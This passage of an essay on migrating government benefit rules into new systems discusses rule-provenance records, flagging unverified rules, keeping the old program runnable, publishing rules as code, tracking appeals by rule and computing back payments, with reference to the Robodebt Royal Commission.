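The result could eventually be better than what most agencies have now. Digital Government Hub describes Rules as Code, an approach in which a government publishes an official version of its rules that computers can use. People could review the law, a plain-language explanation and the code side by side. But all three versions would be official, so a mistake in the code would gain authority as soon as the government published it. The government should therefore state in advance that the law prevails if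 the versions differ.

### Safeguards and their costs

The cheapest protection is a record of where each rule came from and what evidence supports it. A record for the faulty survivors' rule might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Subtract any other pension from the benefit |
| Source in the code | Paragraph 2100, with the version of the program |
| Source in the law | None found yet |
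| Results from the old program | Matched for two claimants who were not survivors |
| Tests written from the rule | Twelve passed (these don't count as evidence that the rule is faithful) |
| Status | Unverified for survivors |

The fourth row shows that nobody has tried a survivor. A parser can record where each rule appears in the code, but a person has to find its legal source. At an average of five minutes per rule, the 60,000 rules in a million lines of code would take 5,000 hours, half the estimated time for reading them all. Someone also has to update the record whenever the rule changes.

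The "unverified" mark should follow the rule into the new system, the manual and any letter that depends on it. Otherwise a clerk will see an ordinary rule and treat it as settled. If half the rules have the mark, though, staff will soon ignore it. The agency should give each mark an owner and a deadline, and have a person review any decision that would end a benefit because of an unverified rule. These steps delay some payments and need staff, so they work only if few rules are unverified.

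Keeping the old program runnable preserves the best source of evidence about what the agency used to pay. The agency can keep a frozen copy with the old rate tables, control scripts and enough stored records to rerun past claims. Programmers don't have to add new laws to the copy, so it costs much less than a full backup system that can take over at any time. The agency still has to pay for a suitable machine or emulator, protect the personal data and retain someone who can run the program. It also can't use the copy to answer questions about laws passed after the switch.

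Publishing the rules lets outsiders find errors that staff have missed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine, and that they explain in plain language how automated decisions work. It also recommended a body to audit automated decision systems. The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

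Publishing the rules takes staff time, because people will ask questions and report errors in rules that turn out to be correct. It can also help people evade fraud checks, so an agency may have good reason to withhold some of the thresholds that trigger an investigation. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on who qualifies and how much they receive, which people are supposed to know.

An agency can also make appeals more useful by recording which rule each one disputes. Staff could then see that people keep winning against the same rule without reading 13,000 decisions. The royal commission recommended that the agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy questions and bring them to senior officials' attention. It also wanted the tribunal to publish such decisions. Counting appeals by rule would help the agency identify these cases, but one well-reasoned decision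 should be enough to start a review, because a rule that affects few people may never produce a second.

When an agency corrects a rule, it also has to correct the past. For each affected person, it adds up the differences between the right and wrong payments:

amount owed = Σ (correct payment − actual payment).

If the missing exception cost a survivor 150 a month for three years, the agency owes 36 × 150 = 5,400. To find everyone affected, it needs the stored inputs for each month and the version of the rule used for each decision. Raising a past payment can affect a person's taxes or other benefits, and some of the people owed money will have moved or died.

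The agency should do this without waiting for people to apply, because most of them won't know they were underpaid. If the wrong rule paid people too much, the agency has to decide whether to ask for the money back. Recovering it may cause hardship to people who relied on the agency's own calculation, while writing it off costs public money. Before sending any demands, the agency should have a person check the new calculation on real cases, since a correction can contain a mistake too.
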